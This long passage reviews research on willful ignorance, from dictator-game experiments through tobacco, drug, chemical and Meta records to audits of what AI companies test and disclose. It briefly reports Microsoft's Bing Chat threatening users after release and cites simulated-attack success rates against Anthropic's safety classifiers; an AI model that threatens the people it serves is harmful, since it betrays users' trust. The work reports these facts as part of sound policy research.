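The size of the effect varies greatly, however. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collects ignorance rates from 14 published studies, which range from 16% to 73% with a median of 44%. It also lists studies that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some in which people made donations. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can greatly change how many people look. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 40% figure to managers at an AI company.

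In *Inconvenient Truths*, Van der Weele (2013) found that people were more likely to choose ignorance when the fair option cost them more, while the size of the other person's benefit made little difference. If managers behave similarly, their willingness to look for a fault would depend more on the cost of fixing it than on the harm it does to users. In other experiments, some people stayed ignorant even when it cost them money, which is harder to explain as a way to save effort.

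### Excuses, indifference and inattention

Someone who doesn't click to see the information may want an excuse to be selfish, or may just not be paying attention. Vu and colleagues separated these explanations by examining the people who did click. If distraction alone determined who clicked, the clickers would be a random sample, and they would choose altruistically as often as people who received the information automatically. The clickers chose altruistically 7 percentage points more often, so people who wanted to help were evidently more likely to click.

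This rules out distraction as the only cause, but it doesn't prove that those who didn't click wanted an excuse. People who will take the $6 whatever they learn have no use for the information. If they skip the button, those who do click will be more generous on average. But these people can't explain the overall fall in altruism, because they would be selfish either way. The fall must come from people who would have been fair if someone had told them the facts, and some of them may have been inattentive.

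The conclusion that selfishness is the main cause is premature, according to tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*. They had 878 people make decisions in three situations, each with some of the payments hidden behind a button:

- Participants divided money between themselves and a charity, so they could gain from not knowing. About 23% stayed ignorant.
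- Participants divided money between two charities and had to choose between a fair split and a larger total. They had nothing to gain personally, but about 20% still stayed ignorant.
- One option gave a charity more money at nobody's expense, so informed participants had no dilemma. About 13% stayed ignorant.

The researchers then used each person's pattern of choices to infer why people stayed ignorant in the first situation. People who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake accounted for 41% of that ignorance. Another 19% came from people who also avoided the dilemma between charities, which suggests that they disliked making trade-offs. A third of it came from people who never looked in any situation, which suggests inattention. Some of the 41% were selfish even with full information, and leaving them out reduces the share that fits excuse-seeking to 21%.

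These are inferences from behaviour, since nobody measured the motives directly. Two other findings support the view that excuses matter. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, found that many people will look at the other person's payments after making their decision but not before. Inattentive people would have little reason to look afterwards. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior*, which combines a laboratory experiment with data from university canteens, found that people who preferred to avoid free information about farming practices responded particularly strongly once they received it, so they were not indifferent. Their response vanished within two weeks, which suggests that a single audit may not change a company's behaviour for long.

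Excuse-seeking is therefore common, but it may account for less than half of the ignorance in these experiments. Someone who sees a manager decline a free test should seriously consider that the manager may have been busy or wanted to avoid a difficult decision.

### Whether ignorance deflects blame

Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, tested whether other people accept ignorance as an excuse. They added an observer who could see what the dictator did and then punish it. When the outcome was unfair, observers gave less punishment to dictators who had chosen not to know than to those who had knowingly caused the same outcome. When the outcome was not unfair, observers punished the ignorant dictators more than the informed ones, treating the refusal to look as an offence in itself.

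Ignorance may protect a company even more than it protected these dictators. Observers in the experiment always knew whether the dictator had looked, but the public seldom learns that a company skipped a test unless something goes wrong. A company whose product is safe will therefore rarely be punished for refusing to check.

*A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews research on how people judge willful ignorance. People generally place less blame on those who chose not to know than on those who knew, but more than on those who were ignorant by accident. In one experiment, participants judged a chief executive who had launched a product without knowing it was harmful. They thought the executive was more likely to have launched it even with that knowledge if the executive had deliberately avoided finding out. People also assign less blame when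 information was expensive to get. This gives a company that skipped a test an incentive to emphasise how much the test would have cost, whether or not that was why the company skipped it.

Overseers may also choose not to know. Stüber (2025), in *The benefit of the doubt*, let observers decide whether to find out what the dictator had done before deciding on a punishment. A substantial fraction chose not to find out and did not punish. A board member or regulator who would have to act on bad news could be tempted to do the same.

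### Making knowledge the default

In the original experiment, people who did nothing stayed ignorant. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, varied this default. When dictators had to click to become informed, 45% stayed ignorant. The share fell to 25% when they had to click one way or the other, and to 3% when they had to click to avoid the information.

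Laziness could explain some of this difference, because people tend to keep whatever default they get. But Grossman and Hua point out that participants readily click to become informed when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. They suggest that ignorance is less useful as an excuse when a person has to choose it actively. Larson and Capra's folders also required an active choice, yet about half of their dictators stayed ignorant. The middle figure of 25% is therefore less certain than the contrast between the two extremes.

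An AI company could apply this result by continuously running a monitor that detects distressed users and sending the results to a named executive unless someone signs an order to stop. The executive could then avoid the information only by refusing it openly. This would help when a company has tests it doesn't run or results it doesn't read, but not when it hasn't built the instruments. It would also be weaker than the experiment, in which each dictator had to refuse the information personally, because one manager's order to switch off a monitor could keep a whole company ignorant for years.

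Publicity may affect behavior less than a change of default does. In the 20-country experiment that Vu and Molho describe, the researchers published some participants' decisions online under pseudonyms, with a negligible effect on donations. The finding may not apply to a company acting under its own name, which has more to lose.

### From individuals to companies

The percentages from these experiments cannot show how often companies avoid knowledge, because companies face different conditions. The dictators in the experiments were individuals who stood to lose about a dollar. The fact they could avoid was accurate, free and immediately available, and nobody could sue them over it. A company has to decide whether to build a test, how good to make it and who sees the results, which may be ambiguous. Its lawyers consider how a written finding would affect the company in court, and its competitors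 might discover the fault themselves.

Experiments with groups come somewhat closer to AI development. In *Shared Responsibilities for Inconvenient Information*, Koh had people decide, alone or in groups of three, whether to learn how their choices would affect an outsider. Groups sought more information when their members shared responsibility than when the experimenter assigned it to particular members. Ignorance also fell when members shared what they had learned. Groups still sometimes stayed uninformed and did more harm than groups that received full information.

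Groups may also avoid facts for reasons other than guilt. *When Collective Ignorance is Bliss* (Ginzburg and Guerra, 2017) studied committees that could vote to learn, for free, how a reform would affect each member. In both the model and the experiment that tested it, committees voted against learning when the members whose votes depended on the facts were more divided than the members who had already made up their minds. *Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) found that belonging to a group raised the value people put on information when members disagreed beforehand, and lowered it when they would disagree afterwards. Managers might therefore leave a study undone to avoid an argument between a company's product team and its safety team.

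Other results suggest that having an excuse may matter less inside an institution. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* reports a null result for decisions about bribes. Its discussion of social norms suggests a possible reason, which is that people have less need of an excuse when they don't regard taking the largest bribe as a serious violation. Employees who see maximising profit as their job may likewise have little guilt to avoid. They could still avoid a test for financial or legal reasons, but the dictator game would then be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, a climate experiment, found that the effect of hidden information varied with how people made the decision. The effect was most noticeable when they chose alone and in one of the voting arrangements.

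A larger company should be harder to keep ignorant if any employee can look and tell the others. If ten employees each independently have a 40% chance of declining to look at freely available information, the chance that all ten decline is about 1 in 10,000. Companies also employ safety researchers and others whose job is to find faults, so finding one counts as good work.

But employees don't decide independently. They may need permission to run a test, and the manager who can give it may also be responsible for the sales that a bad result would threaten. Spiekermann notes that people find it easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. Every dictator in the laboratory saw the button, but a large organisation can stay ignorant without anyone refusing a fact, because the engineer assumes that someone else is checking and the executive never hears that a test was possible.

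Working in an organisation therefore probably weakens the effect where safety staff can run tests without approval and circulate the results. It probably strengthens the effect where one executive controls the test, receives the findings and would have to pay for the repair. Researchers could test this by offering free audits to real product teams and randomly varying who has to approve the audit and who receives the report.

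## Records from tobacco, drugs, chemicals and social media

Until researchers run that experiment, the best evidence about how companies treat unwelcome facts comes from tobacco, drugs, chemicals and social media, where lawsuits, legislators and journalists have opened company files. Evidence disappeared at different stages in these industries, and only sometimes because a company chose not to know.

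### Tobacco: evidence withheld

Cigarette makers, the usual example of corporate dishonesty about risk, were mostly well informed. By the 1960s their own scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, while the companies paid for research and publicity that made the danger look uncertain. A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign of denial and delay. Green later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

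This was manufactured doubt. The evidence existed but had not been released, so a duty to disclose would have forced its release without anyone ordering a new test.

The tobacco industry sometimes avoided finding out how harmful its products were. In 1970 R. J. Reynolds closed the laboratory where its scientists had been studying the effects of smoke on animals, and in 2006 a US federal judge found that the major companies had agreed to keep such research out of their own laboratories. A company can know that its type of product is dangerous and still prefer not to study its own brand, because such a study would be far more useful to someone suing it than general evidence.

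### Ketek: warnings nobody pursued

McGoey studied Ketek, a drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2004 and doctors later linked to liver failure. The FDA had asked for more safety data, and the manufacturer, now part of Sanofi, responded with a trial of about 24,000 patients in ordinary medical practices. One of the doctors who enrolled the most patients falsified data and later went to prison. A contractor's employee who had inspected her clinic told Congress that the manufacturer knew of the warning signs. The company maintained that it had not recognised them as signs of fraud when it submitted the trial.

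The FDA's own inspectors also found problems at the clinic. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that agency managers presented the trial to a panel of outside advisers without mentioning the problems.

Most of the evidence lost here had been collected but not read. The manufacturer had the warnings, but firmly concluding that the data were fraudulent would have made the trial unusable. The FDA also had reason to leave the matter open, since a finding of fraud would have disrupted its review. McGoey argues that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often "battle over who can attest to the least knowledge" of a drug's safety. The FDA had demanded the trial and the company had run it, but the result was still unreliable.

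### Chemicals: tests nobody ran

For most industrial chemicals, no one ever collected the safety evidence. The US National Research Council estimated in 1984 that 78% of the chemicals that American industry produced in the largest volumes lacked even minimal toxicity information. In 1998, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found no basic toxicity data for 43% of high-volume chemicals and a full set for only 7%. The data were missing even though laboratories had standard methods for these tests. The EPA estimated that a basic set of tests would cost about $200,000 per chemical, which is not much for a substance that a company sells by the million pounds.

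The American law professor Mary Lyndon argued in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (1989) that markets reward safety research poorly because buyers can't see a hazard that takes decades to cause disease. Wendy Wagner, also an American law professor, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the courts made this worse. People who blamed a chemical for their illness had to prove that it could cause that illness, and without studies they usually failed. A manufacturer that ran the studies risked giving them that proof.

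The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 had a similar effect. Companies didn't have to test chemicals already on the market, but they had to report any substantial risk they learned of. The EPA could order tests only after making a formal finding, typically that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, so it needed some evidence of danger first. Congress later changed these rules, and the European Union changed similar rules of its own.

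Wagner proposed that courts reverse the burden of proof when a manufacturer has not done minimal testing. The court would presume that the chemical could have caused the injury unless the manufacturer showed otherwise, so staying ignorant would weaken the company's defence.

The figures cover a whole industry, so they can't show why any one company skipped a test. Many managers may never have considered testing, because the law didn't require it and their customers didn't ask for it.

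### Meta's research on its users

Meta's record contains more direct testimony about motive. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, CNBC, 2026) recounts that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, hired social scientists over a decade ago to study how its services affected people. In 2020 some of them worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents that Carrier Management (2025) quotes from a court filing. In the filing, American school districts suing Meta allege that the company then called off further work and did not publish the result.

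In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Meta employee, leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. State attorneys general opened an investigation after The Wall Street Journal reported on the leak, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee how the company responded. He said Meta assigned lawyers to researchers working on sensitive topics and required those researchers to submit their plans, data and reports for approval at every stage. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, alleges that Meta controlled which questions researchers could ask, softened or erased findings, and had recordings and notes destroyed. He also says that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

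His most specific example comes from virtual reality (VR). In one of his surveys, 44% of people using Meta's headsets reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn says that Meta then removed the questions about emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. If he is right, this was strategic ignorance in the narrow, psychological sense, because Meta had a way to measure emotional harm and stopped using it after it produced a result.

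Other whistleblowers gave similar accounts. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, senators from both parties describe a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025). Researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. Meta's legal staff reportedly gave "regulatory concerns" as one reason, including a wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using the platform.

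That reason makes legal sense, because under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a service for a general audience takes on duties towards a user under 13 once it has actual knowledge of the user's age. A survey that identified such children could create new obligations for Meta, as a toxicity study could for a chemical company. Some of the researchers turned instead to reviews in Meta's app store, where they found complaints about underage users and sexual violence.

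The Tech Oversight Project's *Adam Mosseri Haunted by Past Social Media Addiction Comments, Meta Document Deletion* (2026), a campaign group's selection from the transcript of a February 2026 trial, concerns a survey of about 269,000 people on their bad experiences on Instagram. The evidence included a Meta researcher's message to a colleague saying that "for policy/legal reasons" they had to delete the answers about emotional impact without analysing them, and could no longer ask about emotions in surveys. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that the researcher was mistaken and that Meta still had data from the survey. He also said he had never read the survey in full.

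### Meta's reply

Meta denies hiding harm. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the company ended the deactivation study because the method was flawed, not because of its findings. TechSpot reports that Meta believes the documents in the case have been taken out of context. When the VR allegations appeared, Meta called them a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its VR division since the start of 2022, some of them on youth safety.

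The objection to the method has some merit. People who give up Facebook know they have done so and may report feeling better because they expect to. According to the court filing, Meta thought negative press coverage had influenced the answers. Meta also took part in a much larger experiment with outside academics in the same year. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaving Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations compared with leaving it for one week, a very small effect. Project Mercury is therefore weak evidence that Meta refused to learn how its products affect mood.

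The allegations about deleted questions are harder to explain innocently. The figure of 180 approved studies doesn't show whether researchers could ask about emotional harm in any of them. Cost can't explain removing a question from a survey that is going ahead anyway. Privacy might, since teenagers' answers about eating disorders are sensitive, but the whistleblowers say the reasons were regulation and reputation. The whistleblowers had fallen out with the company or objected to its conduct, but several of them describe the same practice independently of the 2026 trial exhibit.

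### The lawsuits and the 2026 settlement

Meta's internal research became central evidence in court. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. The same week, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about safety and failed to protect minors from sexual predators, with a penalty of $375 million, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

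A coalition of states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in August. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified for the states that internal studies showed young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted in public. Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the case settled in the trial's second week. Meta did not admit wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, limit teenagers' use to two hours a day by default, and give an independent auditor wide access to its information. Meta's own total of about $18 billion includes a separate agreement with Texas. The company's profit in the previous quarter was about $16 billion.

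The settlement does not cover the thousands of remaining claims by individuals and school districts. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that at the end of October, Meta settled with two teenagers whose test cases were about to go before a second Los Angeles jury, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

One provision of the Meta settlement reduces the company's legal risk in identifying users under 13. Meta must develop a model that predicts which users are that young. Building it may require children's data, which could expose Meta to claims under the privacy law. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* explains that the states gave up their right to bring such claims over data that Meta keeps solely to detect and remove these users. Meta's promise to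 build the model depends on that release.

Another part of the settlement may have the opposite effect. Each year Meta must test its methods, report the results to the auditor and record its reasons for rejecting improvements. ComplexDiscovery notes that plaintiffs outside the settlement may be able to demand these records, which gives Meta a reason to make them as uninformative as the auditor will accept.

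### How research becomes a liability

A company that studies its users and changes little can fare worse in court than one that caused the same harm without studying them, which is consistent with the economic models of negligence. Managers who watch such a case may conclude that the company should not have run the study.

Companies appear to have drawn this conclusion. TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that jurors in the March trials saw the halted deactivation research and staff surveys about sexual advances. Both juries also heard from Brian Boland, who used to be an executive at Facebook. In his view, the company's own researchers were once fairly free in their work but no longer seem to be.

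Companies feared written records of risk before social media existed. Casper and colleagues quote a guide on the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case in which a car's fuel tank caught fire after a collision and internal communications about the risk helped the plaintiffs win.

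The timing at Meta only partly fits this explanation. By Sattizahn's account, the strictest controls followed the 2021 leak, but Project Mercury ended before any leak. Fear of further leaks could also explain some of the controls, such as limits on which teams could see a report. It explains the removal of survey questions less well, because a company that feared only leaks could have kept the answers and restricted access to them.

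The New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public, and Béjar testified about the difference between what the company's studies found and what it said. Having done the research was therefore not the only reason Meta lost. A company that published its findings and acted on them would have had a better defence.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Similar incentives affect what lawmakers can learn about AI. Casper and colleagues argue that developers decide much of what gets studied about their models and which results become public. They cite Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users after its release in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also difficult to measure in a laboratory, and many academics who study AI have taken money from the industry. If lawmakers wait for strong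 evidence before regulating, they will neglect risks that developers have not studied or disclosed, and developers who want to avoid regulation will benefit from not studying or disclosing them.

Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 aims for process rules, including risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

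The position they criticise comes partly from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "AI policy should be informed by scientific understanding" and that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. A model that repeats instructions from a library book adds little danger, and a costly law against it could burden useful research without making anyone safer. They also wanted policymakers to agree in advance which responses would suit which circumstances.

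Casper and colleagues find these proposals too vague to act on. They also note that five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had undisclosed ties to technology companies. They are right to criticize the omission, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. They compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics, but tobacco executives who asked for more research already had the answer, while researchers who ask how much a new model adds to the risk of a biological attack may not.

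The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and other co-authors argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. Both groups could ask a developer to count how many of its users seem distressed without first having proof of harm.

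They disagree more about what should happen when a developer has not collected the evidence. Chemical regulation shows that a high standard of evidence can fail, because the EPA had to meet one before it could order the tests needed to find out whether a chemical was dangerous. Lawmakers could require strong evidence for costly restrictions but little evidence for an order to test. Wagner's presumption suggests a stronger rule, under which a developer that skipped a cheap, established test could not rely on the missing result in its defence. This would be unfair where no sound test exists, as with many of the slow effects of chatbots.

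Casper and colleagues expect developers to behave better if the public and the courts can read their risk documents. They acknowledge that the information might lead to stricter rules or to liability, and reply that a democratic society should be free to act on what it learns. But a developer's lawyers would see the risk of stricter rules or liability as a reason to write as little as process rules allow.

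### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tobacco companies denied that their product was harmful, whereas the heads of several AI companies publicly warn that theirs could be. A company that wanted to keep the public calm about AI in general would be unlikely to say that it might cause a catastrophe. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) regards this difference as a limit to the analogy, but also notes a cynical reading in which executives stress the danger so that governments will rely on them to manage it.

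But these warnings mostly concern future systems and the industry as a whole. They do a company much less harm than a finding that its current chatbot makes some teenagers more isolated. A developer can be sincere about future risks and still avoid learning about the harm its current products do. Kate Blocker, of the nonprofit Children and Screens, told CNBC after the March verdicts that AI companies study how models behave, but there is a significant gap in research on how chatbots affect child development.

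Social media is the closest of the four comparisons, partly because Meta is itself an AI developer. In their letter, the senators mention a December 2023 Meta survey in which parents asked for more safeguards on generative AI, and they request all of Meta's research on harm to children from its AI tools. But other developers have different managers and histories. OpenAI published its study of heavy users in 2025, when Meta's legal troubles over internal research were already well known.

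The historical record is also a biased sample, because lawsuits open the files of companies that someone has reason to sue. Suppose that 10 companies in 100 suppress research, and that courts open the files of eight of those 10 but only two of the other 90. A historian reading the opened files would find suppression at 80% of the companies they cover, although only 10% of all companies practise it. Each company's archive is biased too, because plaintiffs' lawyers search millions of documents for the most damaging ones.

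The archives also underrepresent companies that never looked for harm, compared with those that looked and hid the result. A company that never commissioned a study has no suppressed study for lawyers to find, and people it harmed may not know whom to sue. To learn how common either practice is, auditors would have to examine a random sample of companies, including those that nobody has accused of anything.

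## Audits of what AI companies measure and publish

Researchers have counted what AI companies publish in research papers, system cards and product documentation, but nobody has examined the internal files of a random sample of companies. The counts include companies that no one has sued, so they avoid the main bias of court archives. When a company publishes no result for a test, however, outsiders can't tell whether it never ran the test or ran it and kept the result private.

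### Research on AI in everyday use

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and three colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety or reliability and sorted them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky settings, such as medicine and finance, and to particular risks, such as misinformation.

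Only about 4% of the companies' papers touched on any of these subjects. After adjusting for shared authorship, the researchers found six company papers on behavioural matters such as persuasion and sycophancy. None covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots.

The universities did little better. About 6% of their papers matched the search, and under half a percent covered behavioural matters, much like the companies' share. Universities have no chatbot sales to protect, so fear of what the research might find can't explain why they neglect these topics. Strauss and colleagues point to a lack of data, since only the companies can see how people use their products.

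The two groups differed more on other subjects. Misinformation appeared in about 1.5% of university papers and 0.5% of company papers. Accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, appeared in about 0.8% of university papers and 1.6% of company papers. Customers will pay for a more accurate model, so the difference fits the economic prediction, though it is based on a few dozen papers.

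The search also missed relevant work. Its behavioural terms included "addictive" and "persuasive" but not "loneliness" or "dependence". None of the behavioural terms appears in the title of OpenAI and MIT's study of heavy users. The researchers also left out system cards, where companies report many of their safety tests.

### What developers report at release

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. They scored each report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each subject, a report got 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

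The team then scored 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. This comparison is unfair to developers. They scored 0 if they ignored a subject such as privacy, but the team found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so it never scored an outsider for ignoring one. The outside studies do show that usable methods exist for some of these subjects, and if academics can test a model for bias without access to its internal records, its developer can too.

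Environmental reporting declined most clearly. The average score fell from 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Some of this decline could be due to a change in which developers were releasing models, but reports from the same developers also became less detailed. An employee of one for-profit developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies "just don't report anything" to avoid looking bad.

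Companies pay for the computing power they use, so they probably have much of this information but don't release it. They may be withholding it to stop competitors from working out how much computing power went into a model. Another interviewee said that some cloud providers won't disclose where a data centre is, which makes its environmental impact harder to calculate.

The researchers interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others blamed a shortage of research staff and the time it takes to design new tests. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common each reason is, but they suggest that neither strategy nor difficulty fully explains why evaluations aren't run.

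Developers report tests of ability far more consistently than tests of safety. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares seven prominent models. Almost all of the developers published scores on standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and coding. A matching table of nine tests of safety, fairness and related qualities was mostly blank, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two.

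Stanford HAI cautions that developers also run internal safety tests, which such a table doesn't count. A developer that uses its own test isn't necessarily hiding anything, but customers can't compare the result with a competitor's, so the developer has less to gain from scoring well on it.

Smaller developers show a similar pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

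Company habits may explain some of the variation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts safety-related words in the cards of models that anyone can download. The count depends more on the developer than on the model's popularity or technical features, which suggests that customer demand is not the main driver of safety reporting. Meta and Google, for example, use more of these words than Alibaba does for its Qwen models. But a high count may mean little, since many cards include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test.

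### Agents and the companies that sell them

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as booking a trip or editing a company's records, with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources, and a second person checked each entry.

Researchers who reviewed 30 AI agents found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that 13 of the agents operate with the highest levels of autonomy, and that only four of those have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

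Staufer and colleagues conclude that developers are more open about what their agents can do than about safety, though the difference in their data is modest. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents and results from internal safety tests for at most five. Most companies published neither, so reluctance to release bad news can't be the only reason for their silence.

The index also makes some products look less tested than they are, because it covers tests of the agent but not of the underlying model. Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish system cards. Those cards only partly substitute for tests of the agent, because an agent can fail through the tools and memory a company adds to the model.

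The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded at all, and four companies provided substantive comments. A company with a good unpublished result could easily have filled a blank in its entry, so the low response rate is evidence that few had one. This evidence is weak because a busy company may also ignore an email from academics.

### Scores for whole companies

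*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies. But some of the decline in disclosure is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It evidently had a method for producing the figures, so immature methods can't explain why it stopped disclosing them.

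Companies that sell mainly to businesses were more open than those that sell to consumers. This fits the economic models, since a large business customer can ask for information before it signs a contract. In the agent index, however, safety information was missing from 66% of the relevant fields for business agents, compared with 44% for chat agents. Staufer and colleagues note that business platforms usually treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance with standards. Customers may therefore be getting the certificates they ask for without any test of how the agent behaves.

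The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used evidence the institute gathered up to June 3, 2026, including companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

None of the nine companies got a higher grade for assessing risks than for sharing information. Anthropic, for example, received a C+ for risk assessment and a B+ for information sharing. The reviewers evidently thought the companies had tested too little as well as published too little. But they could judge only the tests they knew about, so secrecy would also have lowered a company's risk assessment grade.

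### What a blank can mean

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviews public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only OpenAI's cards for its Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. The researchers warn that missing documents don't imply missing safeguards. Testing is also difficult because producing such images can be a crime, even when the purpose is to test a safeguard.

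Companies can also share information outside the company without making it public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. If a developer stopped publishing its results and gave them to a regulator instead, a public index would record a decline even though someone outside the company could now check the results.

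Published results can also mislead. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues recorded whether a report contained an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Most reports also omitted settings that another team would need to repeat the test. These figures cover AI tests in general, but they show how rarely anyone checks a developer's results.

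### Failures in real use

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 model providers. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI, but doesn't know how common most harms and serious incidents are. Providers report cases of child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse is unknown. They also put more effort into collecting feedback about security than about broader safety concerns.

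Exceptions include estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania and of how often conversations with Claude distort a user's grasp of reality. Partnership on AI says that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. That weakens the privacy objection for companies like OpenAI, but not for developers whose models run on other people's computers.

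Deployers may have simpler reasons for not measuring failures. In a business survey that Stanford HAI conducted with McKinsey, 59% of respondents cited gaps in knowledge as an obstacle to responsible AI practices, and 48% cited budgets. Managers who feared what they might find would be unlikely to say so in a survey, but many businesses probably do lack the expertise.

The attacks a safeguard misses are harder to count than the ones it catches. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its constitutional classifiers, which screen messages to and from Claude, cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Nobody can calculate the same rate for real attacks just by counting the ones the classifiers catch.

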